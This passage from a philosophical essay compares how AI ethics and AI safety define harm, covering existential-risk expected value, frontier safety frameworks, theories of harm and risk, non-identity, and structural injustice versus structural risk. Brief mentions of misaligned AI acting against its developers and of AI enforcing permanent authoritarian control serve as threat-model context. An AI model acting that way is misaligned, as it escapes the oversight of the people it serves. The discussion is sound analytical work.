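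Someone must also be able to reduce the risk by 10⁻⁸ and have reason to believe they can. No experiment could detect such a change. Bostrom accepts that the probability of many of these risks can't be rigorously measured, and warns that the analysis behind a very small estimate may be faulty and the true risk higher. This is a good reason not to dismiss small estimates, but the same doubt applies to the claim that a particular project lowers the risk, since the project might do nothing or raise it.

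### Accidents and thresholds

Technical researchers adopted the concern with unwanted outcomes but not the practice of multiplying probability by magnitude. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues define accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from machine-learning systems, for example when designers specify the wrong objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes a fuller version, in which a designer had some task in mind but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". Neither version mentions probability or sets a minimum size for the harm, so both would count a robot breaking a vase as an accident, as well as a robot killing its owner.

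Amodei and colleagues say that they strongly support work on fairness and privacy, but they set it aside as a different class of problem. They separate accidents from discrimination by their choice of topic, since their definition of an accident doesn't exclude discrimination. If Amazon's recruiters had relied on the software that marked down résumés mentioning women's clubs, the results would have been harmful, and presumably neither intended nor expected.

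Later writers have narrowed the word "accident." *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses it for harm that happens without anyone realizing it, as when a missing hyphen led to the crash of the Mariner 1 spacecraft. It calls deliberate harm by people misuse, and a system knowingly acting against its developers' intentions misalignment. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate a computer for someone, limits "unintended behavior" to goal-directed action toward a harmful outcome the user didn't want, which excludes ordinary mistakes.

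AI companies began to include size in their definition of harm when they started writing safety frameworks, which are policies for handling catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For misuse, xAI used a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure.

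AI companies' safety frameworks mostly leave out probability. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company expressed the risk it would tolerate as severity multiplied by probability. OpenAI, for instance, did not make clear what chance of thousands of deaths it would accept. NVIDIA had a formula, likelihood times severity times observability, but apparently did not connect it to any worked-out scenario of harm.

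Most companies instead set capability thresholds, which require certain safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. A model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds if it speeds up progress in AI research to five times the 2024 pace for several months. Such precision is unusual. Many frameworks refer to something like "meaningful uplift" for an attacker without explaining how much help is meaningful.

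Touzet and colleagues object that capabilities are sources of risk, and that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate. Their paper and the scoring of the frameworks both come from SaferAI, which promotes more rigorous risk management, so the agreement between them is not independent. The companies could fairly reply that they can test today whether a model helps with a step in making a weapon, but have little evidence about how often somebody would try, and that a made-up probability could be worse than none. Some researchers still build numerical risk models, with experts supplying many of the estimates.

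Before anyone estimates a probability, the frameworks leave out much of what AI ethics studies. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI and Meta list criteria for deciding which risks to include: a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A stereotype that a chatbot repeats in millions of answers is old, spreads slowly and is hard to measure, so it would probably fail several of these criteria, however much damage it did in total.

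### Do tiny probabilities swamp everything else?

If reducing the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸ is worth a hundred million lives, hardly anything else is worth as much. Suppose a government can either repair a welfare algorithm that wrongly cuts off 100,000 people, or fund a project with a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of preventing extinction. On Bostrom's cautious figure, the project has the higher expected value, even if all 100,000 people would otherwise die. Philosophers call this willingness to accept any sacrifice for a tiny chance of something enormous "fanaticism". The project would outrank ordinary safety work, such as preventing a chatbot from giving dangerous doses, just as it outranks ethics work.

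Many people in AI safety would reply that the probability isn't tiny. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had examined the question typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10–20%, though he stressed that such figures rest on subjective judgement. If the chance of everyone dying were 10%, the expected number of deaths among people now alive would be about 800 million, without counting distant generations or digital minds. This is a good reason to take the field as a whole seriously, but it doesn't settle the choice above, because a given project may have almost no chance of preventing even a fairly likely catastrophe.

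An alternative rule that ignores probabilities below some cutoff seems to exclude even a large danger once someone divides it into enough small ones, each with a probability below the cutoff.

A more principled reply is that value has an upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) describes a hypothetical future in which a hundred billion people live freely and happily on a restored Earth. Hardly anyone would give that up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. If value is limited, no outcome is good enough to justify every gamble, which avoids fanaticism.

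MacAskill and Assadi conclude that the ceiling is not a promising way to defend a focus on existential risk, because it creates problems of its own. How close the universe already is to the limit would depend on how well ancient societies and distant aliens have fared, and it seems absurd that this should affect what anyone does today. Suffering raises a worse problem. Ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad, so badness apparently has no limit. If goodness is limited, even a minute chance of vast suffering outweighs every good future, and it might be best to promote human extinction.

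Bostrom limits the claim to people acting "out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole" and says that there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. This limit is relevant to the welfare algorithm because the government owes money to the people the algorithm wrongly cut off. They are not competing with the project for a donation, and the government would still owe them the money however much good the project might do.

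### Is avoiding catastrophe enough?

Instead of the full sum, Bostrom suggests a shortcut he calls maxipok: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He describes it as at best a rule of thumb. MacAskill and Assadi accept that the long-term future matters enormously, but think following the shortcut can lead to the wrong action.

In a hypothetical case, terrorists could soon make a weapon capable of killing everyone. The risk of extinction this century is 1%, and a strong world government would reduce it to zero. But that government would also permanently entrench authoritarian control, making the whole future 5% less valuable. The expected value of the future is therefore 99% of its full value without the government and 95% with it. Following maxipok would mean choosing the world government, although it is the worse choice by four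 percentage points.

MacAskill and Assadi give a general formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and V the value of the future if humanity avoids it, with 0 marking the situation without the action and 1 the situation with it:

**Change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × V₀ + P₁ × (V₁ − V₀)**

The first term measures the effect on survival, here 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The second measures the effect on how good survival is, here 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The sum is −0.04. Anyone who follows maxipok considers only the first term.

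That would be harmless if every likely future were either nearly worthless or nearly ideal, because improving the futures in which humanity survives would achieve little. Bostrom has conceded that the concept of existential risk is less useful if the value of possible futures varies continuously. One argument for a sharp divide is that any reasonably good civilization will eventually work out what is best and do it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. Different groups might also divide the universe's resources, with some using them well and others badly, which would leave the future somewhere in between.

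A lasting loss of 5% requires an arrangement that can last equally long. MacAskill and Assadi point to AI systems that could copy themselves exactly, check their goals against stored backups and enforce a constitution indefinitely. They judge that such an arrangement is at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to die out, but they have no data to test this. They therefore want to spread power over advanced AI among many countries and companies. Critical researchers in AI ethics also worry about concentrated power, but mostly because of its effects on the people already subject to it.

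### What counts as an existential catastrophe?

Calling something an existential catastrophe already involves a value judgement. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers several definitions and finds that the simple ones fail. "The extinction of the human species" includes humanity's inevitable extinction, even if it comes after the longest and happiest history that physics allows. It also includes humans evolving into an equally flourishing species, but it leaves out a permanent global dictatorship.

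Bostrom's phrase about lost potential covers the dictatorship but leaves open what "potential" means. Greaves concludes that it makes sense only as expected value. If it meant the best future still possible, a regime with a 1% chance of falling would leave humanity's potential intact, even though almost everything worth having is probably gone. On Greaves's reading, an existential catastrophe is roughly an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She would accept either 90% or 50% as a large fraction.

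Applying this definition requires both probabilities and a theory of what makes a future good. Greaves uses the loss from early extinction as her benchmark and acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how bad that loss would be. The loss is enormous if the goodness of a world is the total welfare in it. This is much less clear on "person-affecting" views, which, roughly, judge outcomes by how they affect particular people. Those who think relieving suffering matters far more than adding happiness may not regard early extinction as bad at all. They could still regard a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, but they would need a benchmark other than extinction.

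## Does a harm need an identifiable victim?

When a welfare algorithm wrongly cuts someone off, the victim can be identified. But most of the lives in Bostrom's calculation belong to people who will never be born if humanity dies out, so nobody could ever identify them. Whether such people can be victims depends on what harm is, which philosophers dispute. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley, who surveyed the attempts at a definition, called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it.

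### Three accounts of harm

Most philosophers start from the counterfactual comparative account. An act harms you if you are worse off, on balance, than you would have been without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula that a computer can use:

**Harm = max(0, U\* − U)**

U is how well things actually went for the person, and U\* is how well they would have gone under a default alternative, such as no treatment. If the person gained from the act, the harm is zero. Critics have attacked this account for decades, but accounts of this type are still dominant according to Adam Wingårdh, who raises a new objection to them in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026).

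Feinberg's account of harm as a setback to interests also involves a counterfactual comparison, so the two accounts usually agree. But his requires that the act set back an interest, meaning a stake someone has in how a thing turns out, such as her health or savings. This difference matters when the supposed victim is a group, or a person who was only put at risk.

Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman give non-comparative accounts, on which to harm someone is to cause her to be in a bad state, whatever the alternative was. Harman's list of bad states is "pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death". Shiffrin thinks of harm more broadly, as a condition that sets a person's life or circumstances against her will. In her best-known example, a rich man drops gold from an aeroplane as a gift to strangers, and one piece breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the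 gold and is better off on balance, but he has still been harmed.

The non-comparative account does not easily explain why a loss that leaves someone comfortable is a harm. Richens and colleagues imagine a thief who steals half of a lottery winner's money. The winner is still rich and not in a bad state, yet the thief has surely harmed him.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's software rejects an applicant who would have repaid the loan and bought a house with it. On the counterfactual account, the software harmed her because she would have been better off with the loan. On Feinberg's account, it set back her interest in owning a home. On Harman's account, it harmed her only if the refusal led to something like illness, so a standard example of allocative harm may not be a harm.

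However, the counterfactual account treats too many things as harms. In a well-known example, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it seems odd to say that Batman harmed him. The same is true of the applicant's rich neighbour, who could have lent her the money and didn't.

Beckers and colleagues deal with this by adding a default level of well-being and counting an outcome as a harm only if it falls below that level. The default can vary with custom. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but perhaps not in a European country where nobody expects one. They offer no general rule for setting the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage. Richens and colleagues use a default action instead of a default level, and they also leave the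 choice to the user.

For the applicant, a natural default is the decision that a creditworthy person is entitled to expect from a lender. Measured against that default, the lender harmed her and the neighbour did not. But choosing that default already requires a judgement about fairness. AI ethics researchers who include the word "unfairly" in their definition of allocative harm make this kind of judgement explicit, while formal accounts include it implicitly in their choice of default.

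A different problem arises if the software refuses a loan applicant but a prejudiced loan officer would have overruled an approval. On the counterfactual account, the software did her no harm, because she would have been refused anyway. Philosophers call this pre-emption. In Bradley's version, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The heart attack left him no worse off than he would otherwise have been, but it is absurd to call it harmless. Beckers and colleagues give a military example in which a drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake when rebels were about to kill everyone in it.

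They solve this by holding some of the actual facts fixed while imagining the alternative. The rebels in fact killed nobody. With that fact fixed, removing the bomb means the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths. Similarly, the loan officer in fact overruled nothing, and with that fact fixed, changing the software's decision means the applicant gets her loan. On their full definition, an act harms someone if it leaves her below the default and that act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

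Richens and colleagues reply that this definition blames too many people. They describe an officer who sees a soldier drowning. If the officer attempts a rescue, one enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier, and if he doesn't, another will. He stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter never fired, as the definition allows, a rescue would have worked. The definition therefore counts the officer as having harmed the soldier, although nothing he could have done would have saved him. Richens and colleagues prefer to let the analyst decide which chains of cause and effect to include. This handles both cases but gives the analyst a lot of freedom to get the answer she wants.

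### A social group

Critical scholars in AI ethics often name a whole group as the victim, because they think demeaning images help to keep it subordinate. But philosophers designed the three accounts for individuals. A group feels no pain, so on Harman's account only its members can suffer harm. On the counterfactual account, one can compare how well the members do with and without a system. Feinberg's account most easily allows a group itself to be a victim, if groups have interests of their own. For example, a minority might have an interest in the survival of its language. Speech software could set back that interest even if every speaker switched comfortably to another language. But many philosophers would say that the interest belongs to the speakers.

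The counterfactual account also has difficulty with harms that build up. If a chatbot produces a thousand lists of great soccer players that include no women, removing one list would probably not change any girl's beliefs. On this account, no single list then harms anyone, though the thousand together may. To count that harm, someone who accepts the account has to compare the chatbot with a version that produced none of the lists.

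One can also object to how harm is distributed among groups without counting a group as an extra victim. Two policies might each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000, but people would feel quite differently about them if one policy's victims were all poor African Americans and the other's were chosen at random. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues add up the harm to individuals and then add a penalty if the average harm within a listed group exceeds the population's average by more than a set amount.

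### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Sometimes specific people are harmed, but nobody can tell which ones. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so its recovery rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction, so its recovery rate is also 0.8. The calculation assumes that the allergy is independent of whether a patient would have recovered untreated.

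| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

A system that maximizes survival ranks the two treatments equally, since 80 patients in a hundred recover under each. But of every hundred patients, treatment 2 kills ten who would have recovered without it. With no treatment as the default, the probability of harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, though they cite no study of this.

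No test could identify the ten patients harmed, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a dead patient without the drug. The number harmed also depends on the assumption about the allergy. If the allergy struck only patients who would have died anyway, treatment 2 would harm nobody, and if it struck only patients who would have recovered, the treatment would harm 20. A clinical trial could give identical results in all these cases. Estimating counterfactual harm therefore requires a causal model of why patients respond as they do, as well as data on outcomes.

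Richens and colleagues make a system avoid harm by subtracting the expected harm, multiplied by a weight λ, from the expected benefit to the patient. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treatment 1 scores higher whenever λ is positive. They applied the method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, built from trial data, and found that a somewhat lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's effect by only 2%. They also prove that, for almost any objective that depends only on outcomes, there is a possible change in the environment after which a system with that objective will choose needlessly harmful actions. The proof doesn't establish how likely such a change is.

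Beckers and colleagues get different numbers for the same example. By their count, treatment 1 harms 16 patients in a hundred and treatment 2 harms 20. They take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every other option. All 20 deaths under treatment 2 count as harm, including those of the ten patients the disease would otherwise have killed, because the drug killed them first. Of the 20 patients who die under treatment 1, only the 16 (80%) who would have survived treatment 2 count as harmed, because the other four would have died whatever the doctor did.

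They object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, and leaving patients untreated looks better than giving them treatment 2. Richens and colleagues answer that medicine normally compares a drug with a placebo, and that a drug doesn't harm people merely because another would have worked better for them. The two calculations suit different purposes. Someone assessing a drug's side effects needs to know about the ten, while a family asking whether the hospital chose the right treatment wants to know about the 16.

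Ranking treatments against a shifting baseline can be circular. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) imagine a group of tuberculosis patients who could receive no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak ones. Doctors switch to a new option whenever it would leave at least as many patients better off as worse off. Under this rule, they would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then from strong antibiotics to weak ones. Yet at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics.

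The circle arises because the rule counts how many patients end up worse off, but not how much worse off they are, and changes the baseline at each step. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average outcomes, which can't produce a circle but also doesn't distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2. The score that Richens and colleagues propose can distinguish them without producing a circle, as long as the default stays the same throughout.

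### Is imposing a risk a harm?

If a product exposes five million people to a one-in-a-million chance of death, about five of them will die. Nobody can name these statistical victims beforehand, but under all three accounts they are harmed once they die.

People's intuitions about such victims are less consistent. The philosopher Alastair Norcross pointed out that one premature death seems worse than any number of moderate headaches. Five million headaches seem worse than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since people readily take such a risk when they drive to a pharmacy for a painkiller. But exposing a city of five million to the same risk from a poisonous gas seems worse than one death, so the three judgments are circular.

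Beckers and colleagues explain that people treat the familiar risk of driving as zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk from gas. They suspect that some of the tolerance for driving is reasonable, because people value being able to drive when they like. Even so, about five people can be expected to die in each case, so the risk of driving isn't zero.

Almost everyone in that city will be unhurt, and philosophers disagree about whether these people have been harmed too. Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Beth plausibly wrongs Adam, and the question is whether she also harms him.

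Finkelstein's *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) argues that imposing a risk on people harms them, because they prefer not to be in danger and frustrating that preference makes them worse off. She leaves open whether the law should punish those who impose risks or make them pay. John Oberdiek appeals to autonomy instead, arguing that risk takes safe options away from people, much as a hidden pit makes a path unsafe even for a walker who happens to miss it. Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), a review of his work, explains that he sets aside any injury or distress that follows, so that his objection is to the risk alone. Placani's *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (2017) makes the narrower claim that deliberately imposing a risk on people who haven't consented can be both a wrong and a harm.

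Rowe replies that a risk can't interfere with anyone's interests. If a risk is a degree of belief, it exists in the mind of whoever estimates it, and somebody else's estimate doesn't set Adam back. If a risk is an objective frequency, then a 10% risk means that 10% of people in similar situations get hurt, which is a fact about those people more than about Adam. Rowe accepts that imposing a risk can still be wrong, but thinks there is less to object to if it isn't also a harm. Bowen (2022) concludes in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* that risk is harmful in at most a small range of cases, so its moral importance must come from something else. This is the majority position. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou defends a desire-based view like Finkelstein's and admits that it is widely unpopular.

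Rowe's argument is stronger against Finkelstein than against Oberdiek, because the pit makes the path more dangerous to use, whatever anyone believes about it. But Adam was never going to change his route, and it is hard to say what he lost.

If an AI company releases a system that has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and nothing happens, then on Rowe's view the company has harmed nobody but may have wronged everybody. That possible wrong is enough to justify regulating the company. Rowe's view also makes the expected harm simpler to calculate. An analyst who counted exposure to risk as a harm would have to add it to the expected deaths without counting the same danger twice.

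### People who would not otherwise exist

MacAskill and Assadi worry about a world government that makes authoritarian rule permanent. Such a government would change whom people meet and when they have children, so after a century or two, nobody alive would have been born without it. If these people are unfree but their lives are still worth living, the counterfactual account implies that the government's founders did not harm them, because they wouldn't have been better off without it. The government can still harm one of them later, for example by putting her in prison.

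This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit, James Woodward and Gregory Kavka made well known in the early 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* presents it as three intuitions that can't all be true: an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for somebody; giving someone a flawed life that is worth living doesn't make things worse for her if she could not otherwise have existed; and some acts that create such lives are wrong.

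A non-comparative account removes the second, because the founders can harm people by causing them to be in a bad state even if those people would otherwise never have existed. Shiffrin's version suits this case better than Harman's, whose list doesn't mention lack of freedom. *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem* (Gardner, 2014) defends the general approach, on which some acts harm the people they bring into existence even if those people's lives are well worth living. But every child will feel pain at some time and eventually die. If causing someone to exist in such states is enough for harm, all parents harm their children, and a defender has to explain why most of them do nothing wrong.

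Another response is to treat a group as the victim. The same minority could exist with or without the authoritarian government, even though its members would be different people, so one can compare how it fares in the two cases. Supporters of AI ethics' concern with groups seldom mention this advantage, which holds only if a group can be a victim in its own right.

On non-comparative accounts, people living under the authoritarian government are harmed, but extinction leaves nobody to live even a flawed life. A catastrophe that killed everyone tomorrow would harm about eight billion people on all three accounts. None of the three counts the people who would have been born later as harmed, because people who never exist have no level of well-being to compare, no interests to set back, and no bad state to be in.

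The loss of future generations can still matter. On an impersonal view of value, one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anyone, because it contains less happiness, knowledge or whatever else is good. Bostrom's sum over future lives and Parfit's judgement that a war that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99% both depend on such a view. Much of what AI safety researchers call existential harm is therefore a loss of value, but not a harm to anyone on any of the three accounts.

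Impersonal views have problems too. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that at least some of them lead to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Most people find this hard to accept.

Those who reject impersonal views can still care about more than the eight billion deaths. Many people alive today have an interest in what happens after they die, such as parents who hope for grandchildren or scientists who hope others will continue their work. On Feinberg's account, extinction would set back these interests. But the interests belong to people who already exist, so counting them can't justify a figure anywhere near Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives.

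## What does each field mean by structural harm?

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety both use "structural" for harms that can happen without anyone having done anything clearly wrong, such as a family losing its home or a country going to war. In AI ethics, the term comes from political philosophy and describes a society that keeps some groups in a weak position, while in AI safety it comes from social science and describes surroundings and incentives that push people toward dangerous choices.

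### Structural injustice

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young opens her lecture *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) with an invented case. A developer has bought the run-down city building where Sandy, a white single mother, lives with her two children, and plans to convert it into condominiums. As Lin and Chen (2022) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, Sandy needs a home that suits her children and lets her get to work, but rents are high and landlords want a deposit. She becomes homeless, although no landlord or agent mistreated her and no discriminatory law kept her out of any neighborhood.

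Young located the wrong in how these ordinary decisions combine. On her definition, structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups of people "under systematic threat of domination or deprivation" while giving others power over them or a wide range of opportunities. The structure consists of laws, customs, shared meanings, and the distribution of resources such as public transport. People sustain it through everyday actions, usually without meaning to.

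The philosopher Sally Haslanger offers an explanation for why such arrangements last. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) quotes her view that systemic injustice occurs when an unjust structure persists in a complex system that reinforces itself, adapts, and shapes people's identities to fit it. For example, a woman who expects rejection from technical jobs may stop thinking of herself as technical and never apply. Employers who see few women applying may then conclude that women aren't interested. This cycle would continue even if one employer corrected its software.

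Atoosa Kasirzadeh applied Young's idea to algorithms in 2022, arguing that research on algorithmic fairness did not accommodate structural injustice. Lin and Chen make a similar argument about health care. They say AI bias exists when AI systems interact with other social factors to worsen existing inequalities, so they don't treat it as a property of the algorithm alone. This process can begin before anyone writes code. In the United States, cystic fibrosis mostly affects white people and sickle cell anemia mostly affects Black people. The two diseases are similarly severe, but cystic fibrosis gets 3.4 times as much funding per patient, and researchers tend to build tools where they have money and data. After release, a rich hospital may use a diagnostic system to assist its doctors while a poor one uses it in place of doctors. A system that is equally accurate for everyone could therefore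 still worsen inequality.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) replies that structural injustice is exactly what fairness metrics are supposed to capture. It uses the term to mean a departure from a chosen pattern of distribution, such as equal outcomes for everyone, to the extent that a decision-making system's data can reveal it. This narrower meaning makes structural injustice measurable, but no metric computed on a cystic fibrosis tool could show that nobody had built one for sickle cell anemia.

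### Responsibility without a culprit

People normally blame someone for a harm only if she had enough control over it and knew what she was doing. Nobody in Sandy's story meets both conditions. Young, who was responding to campaigns against garment sweatshops, called this way of assigning blame the liability model and proposed a "social connection model" to supplement it. As Lin and Chen explain, everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it, and can meet that responsibility only by acting with others. This responsibility is forward-looking and doesn't imply blame. What each person should do depends on her power, her privilege, her interest in change and her ability to act collectively. For AI bias, those responsible include executives, engineers and governments, as well as ordinary users.

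Critics have objected to the lack of blame in Young's account and found "connection" and "shared responsibility" too vague. A duty that falls on nearly everyone may also be easy for each person to ignore, although her factors direct attention to the powerful.

The philosopher David Estlund (2020) asks how structural injustice can be wrong if there is no wrongdoer, which he calls the culprit problem. The problem disappears if the social conditions are bad but not wrong, but then Sandy has only been unlucky, and the word "injustice" no longer supports the complaint that AI ethics researchers usually want to make.

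### Structural risk

In 2019, people who worked on AI policy mostly sorted dangers into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, when someone misuses a system or a system malfunctions. A technology can also create danger earlier, by changing the situation in which people make decisions.

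Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which contributed to the outbreak and scale of a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

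AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI processed surveillance data better, a state could track its rival's submarines, missiles and command systems closely enough to destroy them. The rival would then have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself.

An example with invented numbers shows how AI could strengthen the incentive to strike first. Suppose a state would suffer 100 units of damage if its rival struck first. While both arsenals are secure, the state would suffer 90 if it struck first, because the rival would retaliate. If it waits, it suffers nothing unless the rival attacks, so waiting is better as long as the chance of an attack is below 90%. Now suppose AI makes both arsenals easy to find, so that a first strike destroys most of the rival's weapons and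 the striker suffers only 30. Waiting is now better only if the chance of an attack is below 30%. Each side knows the other can make the same calculation, so both have more reason to expect an attack.

Both states would still much prefer peace, and war could begin without any AI system malfunctioning or firing a weapon. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible the nuclear scenario is.

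Existing pressures can also make AI more dangerous. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone after engineers had turned off its emergency brake. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the brake to have prevented the crash. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the project.

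For Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the structural perspective is distinctive in assuming that, in many situations, changing one agent's behavior would leave the level of risk much the same. The Uber crash fits this assumption only partly. One engineer might have saved the victim by leaving the brake on, but the pressure to take similar risks would have remained. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, acknowledges that structural risks can overlap with accidents and misuse, and warns that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Looking for structural causes in every kind of harm is therefore more useful than treating structural risk as a separate third kind.

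### How the two ideas differ

| | Structural injustice | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|
| What the structure is | Norms, shared meanings and the distribution of resources | Incentives and the environment in which people compete |
| Who is harmed | Groups in weak social positions, while others benefit | Potentially everyone, including the people making the choices |
| Whether the harm is present | Usually yes | Often not yet |
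| Baseline | A more just society | The danger there would be under other incentives |
| Who is responsible | Everyone who helps sustain the structure, in different ways | Mostly left open, though governments and institutions have to coordinate the remedy |

The difference affects how people classify biased software. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention "accidental algorithmic bias" as a risk that single companies or countries can appropriately address. Lin and Chen disagree because they think fixing the algorithm leaves most of the problem in place. According to Fearnley and Habli, a 2023 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, also lists discriminatory hiring algorithms as accidental harms. The report reserves "structural harms" for changes in social, political or economic dynamics, such as the erosion of democratic institutions. A follower of Young would count discriminatory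 hiring algorithms as structural harms too.

Structural risk and structural injustice are closer on causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list segregation, which is very close to Young's own subject, alongside climate change and war as outcomes that can arise without anyone wanting them. The two ideas differ more over the baseline. A structural risk usually involves a change for the worse, whereas a structural injustice can continue for generations without getting worse. Lin and Chen define AI bias as making inequality worse, but they also criticize systems that merely reproduce it. On the counterfactual account of harm, a system that preserves an unjust hierarchy harms nobody if the baseline is the existing society, so calling it harmful requires comparing it with a fairer one.

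Neither idea makes it easy to identify a culprit. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, while "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. A company that knowingly takes a risk because its competitors do might welcome that description as a way to avoid blame. Young's approach offers some protection against this because she kept the liability model for individual wrongdoing.

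### Ten employers and one screening model

Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply to all ten large employers in a city. Each employer screens applicants in its own way and wrongly rejects 30% of them. If these errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, so almost everyone passes at least one screening.

The employers then all buy the same screening model, which also wrongly rejects 30%. Each employer makes as many errors as before, but now they all reject the same 300 people, who can't get past the first stage at any of them. Researchers call this reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", a term in the title of a paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), which takes a structural approach to equal opportunity, cites their work.

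No employer needs to have acted badly for this harm to occur. The model is cheaper than human screeners and no less accurate, so a firm that refuses it pays more for screening than its competitors. If one firm went back to its old method, it would pass 210 of the 300 applicants, but it could offer them only its own vacancies.

On Young's account, the harm has already occurred. Suppose the model marks people down for gaps in employment, and most of the 300 took time off to care for relatives. Custom assigns this work mainly to women, and employers treat the resulting gap as a sign of unreliability, so the model turns an existing disadvantage into exclusion from a whole city's jobs. Other applicants benefit because they face less competition. The case would be harder if the 300 had nothing in common except being rejected because of a quirk in the model, but Young might still count them as a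 group, since Sandy's position in the housing market makes her vulnerable whatever her race. The employers, the vendor, the city government and perhaps the applicants who benefit would share responsibility.

A researcher looking for structural risk would worry that all ten employers now depend on one product. Competition led each employer to accept this dependence, though none would have chosen it for the city as a whole. A faulty update could reject every nurse on the same morning, and if several of the employers were hospitals, patients might die. This danger is new even though each employer wrongly rejects the same number of applicants as before. Total output may also stay the same if the employers fill as many jobs with equally good people.

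The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. A faulty update would do much less damage if the vendor tested every update on one employer first and kept the old version as a backup, but the 300 would still be excluded. If the vendor stopped penalizing employment gaps, many of the 300 would get interviews, but all ten employers would still depend on one model. Requiring employers to use several independent models would help with both problems, unless the models all learned the same bias from similar data.

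### Can ordinary harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

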